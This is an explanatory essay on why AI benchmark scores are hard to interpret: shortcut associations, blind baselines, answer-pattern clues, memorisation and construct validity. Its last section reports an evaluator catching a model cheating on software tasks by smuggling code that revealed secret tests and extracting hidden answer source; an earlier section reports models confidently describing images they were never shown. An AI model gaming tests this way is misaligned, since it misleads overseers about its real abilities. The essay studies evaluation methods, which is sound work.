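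In another experiment, the researchers weakened the association without giving the model any examples. A vision-language model turns a picture into a series of vectors called image tokens. The researchers used a method that matches these vectors with words to find the tokens that stood for the animal itself, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model wrote its answer. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose from 32.1 to 46.3 per cent on legs and from 80.3 to 95.3 per cent on colours. When the researchers blocked the same number of other tokens at random, its accuracy was 28.2 per cent on legs and 83.8 per cent on colours. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on legs rose from 40.9 to 58.8 per cent when the animal tokens were blocked.

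This method resembles RoboShot's subtraction, but it targets the animal instead of the background. The result is some of the clearest evidence that an association overrode an existing ability, because the model answered more questions correctly with less of the picture and no new information. On usual pictures, blocking the same kind of token lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 4.7 points, as expected if the association had been helping there. Like RoboShot, the method works only if someone first names the thing that triggers the association.

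### Where examples did not help

Worked examples helped less when the edited animals had four or five legs than when they had fewer. The association conflicts with the picture in all these cases, so the researchers suspected that counting itself was the problem. They tested this with 450 pictures, each showing 8 to 16 plain shapes. These pictures had no association to overcome, but the examples still gave no consistent benefit, and for some numbers of shapes, such as 10 and 15, accuracy fell below the zero-shot score. Examples can apparently bring out an ability that a model already has, but 16 of them are not enough to create a reliable one.

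Even after 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B counted the edited legs correctly only 35.8 per cent of the time. It could count up to eight circles almost perfectly, but legs overlap and are harder to tell apart. The errors could come from weak counting, from the association or from both, and the experiment does not separate these causes. Gemma-4 31B reached 70.1 per cent on the same pictures, so most of them contain enough information for a correct count.

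Long prompts can also cause errors, so a drop in accuracy does not always mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. The 4B version of Qwen3.5 counted circles correctly 95.0 per cent of the time without examples, so it had the ability, but its accuracy was only 23.3 per cent with 16 examples. The researchers suggest that the length of the prompt may have caused the drop, since prompts with 16 or 32 pictures can exceed 100,000 tokens.

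The choice of examples also makes a large difference. For Qwen3-VL 32B, accuracy on legs varied across the ten sets of examples with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. This may help explain why Vo and colleagues saw less benefit from examples. The Princeton researchers argue that the earlier tests used too few examples, with too little variety in the answers. In the Princeton tests, turning on the models' reasoning made no consistent difference, though the researchers limited it to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning had helped only a little in CounterCount.

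### When another shortcut takes over

Weakening one association can make a model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023), which introduced the UrbanCars test, reports that training methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on others.

Weakening one association can cause new errors even if the other does not grow stronger, because the two may have been cancelling each other out. In an invented example, a model classifies a pickup on a country road with a traffic light beside it, and positive numbers favour "country car". The vehicle contributes 0.3, the road 0.5 and the traffic light −0.6, so the total is 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If a repair removes the road's contribution, the total becomes −0.3 and the answer is wrong.

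Trying to weaken an association can also teach a model a new shortcut, as fine-tuning on SpuriVerse may have done. This is less of a concern for the Princeton results, because the examples included both usual and edited pictures. Overall accuracy on the usual pictures hardly changed, so the large models had not simply learned to prefer unusual answers.

If subtracting the background corrects an error, the background contributed to that error. But other associations may still affect the model's answers, and a test that varies only the background will not reveal them.

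### Whether the model is still zero-shot

A model that receives 16 worked examples is no longer zero-shot in the sense of the GPT-3 paper. The other repairs differ in how much they add to a plain description of the task:

| Repair | What it needs besides the task description | Changes the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | A list of general prompt templates | No |
| RoboShot | A language model's list of misleading and useful features | No |
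| TIE* | A description of the misleading feature | No |
| Blocking image tokens | The name of the thing that triggers the association | No |
| Worked examples | Labelled pictures | No |
| Unlearning | Pictures sorted by object and background | Yes |

SAGE and RoboShot use no labelled examples, so they still count as zero-shot by the usual definition. Whether TIE* and token blocking count is debatable. They use no labelled examples either, but they require someone to know in advance what misleads the model, and a user with a new task often will not know this.

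Whether to include examples in the test depends on what the test is for. Including them is more informative when the question is whether a model can detect a third leg, because a zero-shot failure could have several causes. Someone who plans to use the model with only a description needs the zero-shot score, since it measures performance under those conditions.

Examples can raise a model's score without improving its accuracy in ordinary use. When Qwen3-VL 32B counted legs, 16 examples raised its accuracy by 32.6 points on edited pictures but lowered it by 7.0 on usual ones, according to the study's breakdown by task. At those rates, the examples improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18 per cent of the pictures are exceptions. The threshold for the 235B model is almost the same. On ordinary animal photographs, both models would probably count legs more accurately without the examples.

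## Tests answered without the information they are about

A model can correctly say how many legs most dogs have without seeing a picture. Researchers measure how much of a test it can answer this way by asking the same questions without the pictures. The score is called the blind baseline.

Suppose a model scores 80 per cent with the pictures and 55 per cent without them. The pictures must then have turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 25 of every 100 questions. The model can get another 55 right without the pictures, but the score without pictures doesn't show how it reaches those answers when it has them.

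### Leading models without the pictures

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. Three cover radiology, microscopy and medical exams, one covers university subjects, and two use videos. The researchers removed the images and video frames but left the prompts unchanged, so a model might still be told to answer "based on the microscopy image". On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent and was highest for the medical ones.

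Models often don't mention that a picture is missing. On a separate set of 200 questions without pictures, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57 to 75 per cent in 14 models. These rates measure unjustified confidence, which doesn't necessarily lead to high scores.

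### Correcting for chance

The ratio that Asadi and colleagues use does not correct for lucky guesses. On yes/no questions with evenly divided answers, a model that guesses scores 50 per cent. If a model scores 70 per cent with the pictures and only guesses without them, the ratio is 50/70, or 71 per cent. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions.

To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is then $A=k+(1-k)c$, which gives $k=(A-c)/(1-c)$. Comparing the share it knows without pictures to the share it knows with them gives

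$$\text{corrected ratio}=\frac{A_{\text{blind}}-c}{A_{\text{with pictures}}-c}$$

In the yes/no example, the correction lowers the ratio from 71 per cent to zero. If the blind score were 60 per cent instead of 50, the correction would lower the ratio from 86 per cent to 50.

For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each answered correctly without pictures, which is enough to calculate both ratios. MedXpertQA-MM, the medical exam benchmark, has five options per question. They describe MMMU-Pro, the benchmark of university subjects, as having four.

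| Benchmark | Model | With pictures | Without | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

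The correction lowers the average ratio from 64 to 47 per cent, so "about half" describes these results better than "70 to 80 per cent". The effect is still real, because all six blind scores are 18 to 29 points above chance.

Gemini 3 Pro's uncorrected ratios are also lower than the headline claim implies. Asadi and colleagues state that every model's blind accuracy was larger than its gain from the pictures, which would put every ratio above 50 per cent, but Gemini 3 Pro's ratio is 49 per cent on MedXpertQA-MM and 47 per cent on the microscopy benchmark. The counts may come from a different run than the headline figures.

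When some answers are more common than others, a model can score higher than an even guess by always giving the most common one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a text-only medical model 452 questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung. It scored 91.8 per cent, higher than the three multimodal models that used the X-rays. But the finding in question was present in every case, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. When the researchers used a larger set of questions and gave equal weight to cases with and without the finding, the text-only model scored 49.4 per cent.

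Subtracting chance can change which benchmarks look worst. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) compared six public medical benchmarks after subtracting chance, using the higher of Gemini 2.5 Pro's blind score and the score from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The blind score was 63.3 per cent on PathVQA's yes/no questions, only 13 points above chance, and 46.7 per cent on MedXpertQA-MM, 27 points above chance.

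Abbasi and colleagues built a benchmark of brain scans, dropping question types that nearly always had the same answer and balancing the rest. This reduced the score models got without seeing the scans from over 80 to 44.6 per cent, about 5 points above chance. But a test with a low blind score can still be a poor test of vision. On the public test questions, the best model they report scored 47.5 per cent with the scans, while always giving the most common answer scored 49.4. Two doctors averaged 48.9 per cent on a sample of questions. A person can't read some of the correct answers off the scan, because they come from software measurements or clinical records.

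### Telling the model to guess

A blind score also depends on what the model is told about the missing image. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three of the benchmarks again, but this time told it that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. In MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model which behaves as if it had a picture can use hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. This is possible, but the note also included a request to give a reason for the answer, and it may have made the model more cautious. The comparison involved only one model.

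Test designers often look for questions that don't need the picture by asking models to guess, but this can miss some of them. Scoring refusals as errors causes a similar problem. In the chest X-ray study, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about a finding when it had no image, so this scoring would give it a blind score of zero even if it could have guessed many of the answers.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

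In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it scored higher than all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 per cent.

The human scores in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, came from three radiology residents, who are doctors still in training. They answered questions on 200 cases, and the best scored 77.3 per cent. Unlike the text-only model, the residents had not practised on thousands of similar questions with the answers supplied.

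GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's questions and answer options from radiologists' reports, without using the X-rays. A language model that writes hundreds of thousands of questions may well word the right and wrong options differently. More than a third of the questions concern absent findings, for which a rare disease would often be a safe choice. The text-only model could learn these patterns from its 100,000 examples.

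This result therefore shows a flaw in the test. A high score on this benchmark from any model trained on its public questions is weak evidence of skill at reading X-rays. The result is not evidence of a zero-shot association, because the model learned from labelled questions in the test's own format, and a model without that training may be unable to use the same clues.

### Training on the test set

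Brown, Yang and colleagues turn this kind of training into a routine check in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them with the correct answers, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been tested. The model never trains on the questions it is tested on, so any improvement must come from what the questions have in common.

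The check used Qwen2-7B. Scores are the average probability the model gives the correct option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close its answer is to the correct one.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require vision) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
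| VideoMME (general videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains use questions built from templates. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench, 64 questions are about whether books or another object is closer to the camera, and the books are closer in 60 of them. An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns. Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training raised its MMStar score by 5.4 points and its score on those VSI-Bench questions by 13.6.

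Models can learn these patterns without access to the test. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. The first figure alone could therefore overstate how much better the model had become at judging space.

The gains are lower bounds, since a stronger text-only model might find more patterns. They also vary somewhat between runs, from about 13 to 18 points on CV-Bench. On MMMU, the model gained 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities.

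### Word patterns in text benchmarks

Text-only tests have similar flaws. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, on subjects such as legal reasoning, cause and effect, and spatial relations. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from surface features of each question, mainly its words and pairs of neighbouring words. These classifiers can't follow an argument, so this check removes the ability being tested rather than the information needed to answer.

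The researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which applies the same correction for chance as the formula for $k$ above. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It was above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on a few, including one about whether a proposed law matters to a company. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.6 means 80 per cent accuracy.

It is less clear whether language models use these word patterns. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared models' accuracy on questions the classifiers got right and questions the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Writer tended to do better on the questions the classifiers got right, but the statistical evidence was moderate. Those questions might also be easier, and the researchers call their findings inconclusive. As with the chest X-ray model, the classifiers had training examples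 from each benchmark that a zero-shot model doesn't have.

### Three sources of blind success

A model can answer a question about a picture without seeing it for at least three reasons, and a blind score adds them together.

| Source | Example question | How a model can answer without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | "How tall is the refrigerator?" | Most refrigerators are of similar height |
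| Clues in the wording or options | "How many chairs are in the room?" | The answer to the test's counting questions is usually "2" |
| Memorised items | "What does the sign above the door say?" | The model saw this question and its answer in pretraining |

The refrigerator question comes from Brown and colleagues, and the other two are invented to match the descriptions. Of the sources, world knowledge most resembles the associations in earlier sections. It gives the canonical answer, which would mislead the model if the refrigerator were unusually small. Clues are specific to a particular test, although a model may learn question writers' general habits in pretraining.

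Text-only scores from models without special training cannot separate these sources. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five such models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and collected eight answers per question from each. Average accuracy was 66.7 per cent on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU. Many diagram questions probably need only school science, but a clue in the options or a memorised answer would also raise the score.

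Brown and colleagues identify clues by training a model on the other questions in a test, because what the model learns from one question helps it answer another. *MedQA-MM* (2026) also separates the clues by source, training one model on the answer options alone and another on the questions and options together. If the options alone are enough to answer a question, the clue can't come from the question's wording.

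World knowledge and memorised items are harder to tell apart. GPT-4o answered 52.3 per cent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, while training on the test hardly helped Qwen2-7B. Brown and colleagues therefore attribute most blind success on MMMU to knowledge. Memorised items would produce the same result, since a memorised answer helps with only one question. Brown and colleagues also found that blind scores on MMMU rise with the size of the language model, but larger models may have both more knowledge and more memorised items.

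New questions on the same subjects would better separate world knowledge from memorised answers. World knowledge should help as much with the new questions as with the old ones, but memorised answers should not help with the new ones. Asking a model to continue a question word for word, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles, also tests for memorisation. Asadi and colleagues report weaker evidence of memorisation in Gemini 3 Pro, whose blind accuracy rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. The name might have helped the model recall particular answers, or only the kind of answer that benchmark usually has.

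### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

An obvious fix is to delete such questions. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without pictures, leaving about a quarter of each of three benchmarks.

Chance accounts for much of this loss. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on $1-0.8^3$, or 49 per cent, of the questions. With four options, the figure is 58 per cent. The actual losses were 74 per cent on MedXpertQA-MM and 75 per cent on MMMU-Pro, so many of the deleted questions may have had nothing wrong with them.

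The remaining questions are also biased against the models. All three models answered every one of them wrongly without the picture, so a model that gives the same answer with the picture will be wrong again. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5 per cent on the full set to 15.4 per cent on the remaining questions, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the three models.

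Yuan and colleagues used 40 answers per question to reduce the effect of chance. They removed a question if more than half of its answers were correct, or more than 80 per cent for yes/no questions, which eliminated 40.7 per cent of the questions. After two further steps to remove questions that were too easy or faulty, the average score of 27 models was 20 points lower, but their ranking hardly changed.

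Even with more answers per question, accuracy on the filtered test can be much lower than in ordinary use, because the filter removes cases where the learned association leads to the right answer and keeps those where it leads to a wrong one. If a test asks how many legs each of 100 dogs has, blind models will answer "four" every time, so the filter will delete the ordinary dogs and keep any with three legs.

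Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54 per cent of VSI-Bench's questions. The score of their trained LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them, which widened the gap between the two scores. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap, so the rules had found questions that depended less on the videos. Rewriting questions or balancing their answers avoids deleting so many.

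### Models that can answer blind but still look

A high blind score does not prove that a model ignores the picture when it has one. If the picture and the text both point to the right answer, the model may use both, and removing the picture will leave its answer unchanged. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) studies natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. The researchers chose items that a model could label correctly from only part of the text, then edited the rest so that the correct label changed. Models that received the whole text could still give the new label, although their training data contained the same misleading clues.

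Lotfinia and colleagues ran a similar test with chest X-rays. They kept each question but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. The table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original X-ray.

| Model | Answers kept with no X-ray | Answers changed, new X-ray with the same correct answer | Answers changed, new X-ray with the opposite correct answer |
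|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | declined to answer | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

Qwen3-VL-32B responded to medical content in the X-rays, even though it kept nearly two-thirds of its correct answers without them. When the X-ray was swapped for another, it changed its answer almost twice as often if the new one called for a different answer than if it called for the same answer. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both cases, so they did not follow the finding. Testing the models without X-rays could not have established this difference on its own. The results without the X-ray also varied with what replaced it. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5 per cent of the questions with no image, but to none of them when given random noise.

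A model can use the picture without using it well. When the X-ray was replaced with one that made the original answer wrong, even Qwen3-VL-32B kept about half of the answers it had first gotten right.

Paired pictures, like the edited images in earlier tests, can also prevent models from doing well without seeing the images. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) uses pairs of pictures that share a question but have opposite answers. A model that always gives the same answer without the picture gets exactly one of each pair right, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the model scores zero, however much it knows about the subject.

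## Why a flexible model's score is hard to interpret

Withholding the picture exposes one kind of unintended route, but a model may have others that nobody has thought to test. Some researchers argue that this problem gets worse as models improve. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A score is evidence of an ability only if a model without that ability would be unlikely to reach it.
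- Test makers judge what an item requires by how people solve it.
- A model with more knowledge and flexibility has more ways to reach an answer, including ways that people don't have.
- Therefore, the most capable models, which people most want to measure, have the scores that are hardest to interpret.

Bayes' rule makes the first premise precise. Let $A$ mean that the model has the ability and $S$ that it gets a high score:

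$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(\text{not }A\mid S)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid \text{not }A)}$$

Suppose a model with the ability has a 90 per cent chance of a high score. If an inflexible model without the ability has a 5 per cent chance, a high score multiplies the odds that an inflexible model has the ability by 18. If a flexible model without the ability has a 60 per cent chance, a high score multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Starting from even odds, the probability of having the ability rises to 95 per cent for the inflexible model and 60 per cent for the flexible one.

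The argument has a limit, because a more capable model is more likely to have the ability in the first place. If the odds that the flexible model had the ability were already 4 to 1, then by the formula a high score would raise the probability from 80 to 86 per cent. We could be fairly confident that the model had the ability, but very little of that confidence would come from the test.

### Mitchell's and Fodor's versions

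Melanie Mitchell wrote *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) in response to a *Nature* headline with the same wording. The headline relied on benchmarks named after general abilities, such as reading comprehension. Mitchell objects that a system can outscore people on such a benchmark without being better at the ability it is named after. The system may have seen the questions in training, relied on patterns from similar questions, or used a shortcut. Its score also may not predict real-world performance the way a person's score would.

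Mitchell thinks that large language models probably have an "unprecedented ability" to find subtle associations that predict the right answers. Her examples are of simpler systems, such as one that learned to recognise skin cancer partly from rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant growths. They show that shortcuts can produce high scores, but they are not evidence that larger models find more of them.

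In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raised a related objection to ImageNet and to GLUE, a collection of language tests. They questioned the benchmarks' construct validity, meaning how well a test represents what it is supposed to measure. Any dataset is finite, and its makers often choose tasks for convenience, so it can't represent the whole of vision or language. This objection would apply even to a model that approached every item in the intended way.

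Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, focuses more on how test makers judge difficulty. Playing chess takes intelligence in people, but a program can do it without being generally intelligent. The makers of FrontierMath, a collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems, wrote that the problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replies that this may be true for people, but nobody has shown it for language models. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so a model might reach it by sophisticated guessing.

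He finds some evidence for this in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Human experts scored about four times as high as non-experts on the hardest questions, but only twice as high on the easier ones. Language models scored about the same on both sets of questions. The models probably don't answer the questions as people do, but that doesn't mean their method is superficial. A model that has read much of the scientific literature may find an obscure question no harder than a common one.

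Another of Fodor's examples is predicting the results of neuroscience studies, at which language models beat human experts. In a follow-up study, researchers trained models on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order, and these did as well or slightly better. Fodor concludes that the models do not rely on the features that people use. But reversed text contains the same information as ordinary text, so a model could learn the same scientific relationships from it. The result shows that people and models can need very different things from a text, but not what the models learned.

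Mitchell's keynote at a 2025 machine-learning conference, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, recommends borrowing experimental methods from research on babies and animals. Researchers in those fields also can't assume that their subjects solve a task as an adult human would.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell and her colleagues also looked directly for unintended ways of solving a task. They used 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

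People saw the grids as pictures, while in the main tests the models received them as tables of digits, each digit standing for a colour. The researchers asked both people and models for the rule as well as the final grid, then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one.

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
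| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

Judged by the grids alone, o3 did slightly better than people, but its rules were less often the intended ones. In one task, the right answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the digits that appeared least often. This produced the right answer, although the digits were only arbitrary labels for colours. A person looking at the coloured grid could not have used this rule, and the puzzle's designers had little reason to guard against it.

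The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of these were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be about 26 per cent, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true share could well be above 7 per cent. People might also use more shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours, which nobody has tested.

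A stated rule may also differ from how the model solved the task. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. This makes the rules useful evidence, though a model could still reach an answer one way and output a rule that fits it but describes another. When the researchers repeated 48 items three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55 per cent of cases. The overall share of rules in each category stayed stable, so these shares are better evidence of a model's general tendency than of its approach to any particular puzzle.

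When the models received pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2 per cent of tasks but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. The models often identified the rule but misread details such as the size of the grid.

### Whether a general model can exploit a particular test

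One reply is that flexibility doesn't give a model more ways to succeed only on tests. Unlike a model trained on a benchmark's own examples, a zero-shot model has no chance to learn that benchmark's quirks, such as the fact that the books in CV-Bench are nearly always closer to the camera than the other object. The patterns it uses must come from its general training. If they give good results on dozens of unrelated tests, they should also work on other tasks of similar difficulty.

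This reply works well when the unintended route depends on clues in one test. The text-only model that outscored radiologists, for example, had first trained on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark. The reply is weaker when many tests share an association with the pretraining data, such as the one between polar bears and snow, because the association can raise a model's scores on all those tests and still cause errors elsewhere. A short task description doesn't determine how the model will handle a polar bear on grass, because that depends on what it learned in pretraining.

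The reply also assumes that nobody trained the model for the test. Fodor points out that OpenAI trained o3 on public tasks from ARC, the older, harder puzzle collection that ConceptARC is based on. Beger and colleagues looked for signs of such training in a later model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". The puzzles stayed the same, but average accuracy over two runs fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the original collection, and from 23 to 15 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

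The researchers suggest that the model had become too closely fitted to the usual digits. Some of the drop may have occurred simply because tables of digits are much more common in ordinary text than tables of punctuation marks. The model kept about four-fifths of its score on the first collection and two-thirds on the second, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

A comparison of old and new puzzles gives a similarly mixed result. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new tasks for each ConceptARC idea. Eight reasoning models with publicly available parameters averaged 54.4 per cent on the original tasks, which have been public since 2023, but 31.2 per cent on 1,600 new ones. The models may have seen the original tasks in training, or the new ones may be harder. For instance, the new counting tasks show the count as coloured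 stripes over the grid, which may be a less familiar format.

### When the route does not matter

Another reply is that a score can be useful even if it isn't evidence of an ability. Users often want to know only how frequently a model will be right on their own material. They can estimate this from its score on a test that resembles that material, however the model gets its answers.

The CLIP model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass. If 5 per cent of the photographs in a collection showed grass, it would be right about 96 per cent of the time. Its reliance on snow would hardly matter to someone sorting pictures from the Arctic. If half the photographs showed grass, though, it would be right only 84 per cent of the time. In the two-route estimate for counting parts, relying on the usual number likewise helped while exceptions were rare.

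According to Raji and colleagues, this is close to how such benchmarks began. In the 1980s, researchers used shared tests for narrow practical tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation, and a test was good if it resembled actual use. The reply works well for claims about such tasks, but it doesn't support the claim that a model understands language or reasons abstractly, because that claim implies success on material unlike the test.

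Even a user who cares only about results may need to know how a system reaches them. Suppose a hospital photographs every growth, harmless or not, beside a ruler. A system that treats rulers as a sign of cancer would raise many false alarms there, even if it had done well on an ordinary test. The hospital could predict this only if it knew that the system relied on rulers.

### People take unintended routes too

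People also get marks in ways that examiners did not intend, such as memorising old papers or guessing from the wording of the options. Fodor mentions that coaching for an IQ test raises people's scores but makes the scores less predictive of how they do on other tasks. Examinations for people are still useful despite this, so unintended methods do not make every score uninterpretable.

Exams for people are useful because examiners know roughly which unintended ways people answer questions and can limit them, for example by writing new questions or restricting how often someone takes the same test. Psychologists have also spent decades studying which scores predict which kinds of later performance. Someone who does well in a mathematics exam can usually do similar mathematics elsewhere, even if we don't know how they solved each problem.

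Fodor argues that research on language models lags far behind in this respect. A test that predicts real work for one model may also fail to predict it for another, since the two may have trained on different data. The comparison with people therefore weakens the argument but does not defeat it. A test can still be useful when a model reaches answers in unintended ways, provided that researchers check what the scores predict for that kind of model.

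### Results that stand whatever the route

For some tasks, a correct result is valuable however the model found it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Nobody knew a solution to any of them in August 2026, so a model trained only on earlier data can't have memorised one.

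Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, mostly outside the benchmark's rules. The model solved the same two conjectures every time it tried them, ten times in all. On three others, it succeeded in four of ten attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts on the rest. Together, these attempts cost over $220,000.

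Fodor's objection that FrontierMath checks only the final answer doesn't apply to Lean proofs. The program checks the whole argument, so a lucky guess would not pass. The checker could contain a bug, or the Lean statement might not match the original conjecture, but these doubts are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom reviewed all the statements that an AI system had translated into Lean for the benchmark.

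But a proof supports a narrower claim than most test scores are meant to. It shows whether the conjecture is true and that the model could settle it, but not which other problems the model can solve. GPT-6 Astra might know a technique that happens to suit two of the conjectures, and its failures on most of the others show that one success is a poor predictor of the next.

The failures are also hard to interpret, because a model may find the central idea but run out of money before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. OpenAI's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines proved an existing result that the 18-page version could cite.

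By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had also solved 17 of the 68 open problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems when it compares models, but this makes the test smaller each time.

### When a model cheats on the test

A model can also raise its score by a route that has nothing to do with learned associations. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on what METR did with the attempts in which it caught the model cheating:

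| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

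An association from pretraining reflects what is usually true. Here the model got the answer from the test environment, so the checks for associations would not have detected this. Even if METR had used paired versions of a task with different answers, a model that could read the hidden files would have found both answers. METR thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on the model's tendencies and partly on the wording of the prompts and instructions.

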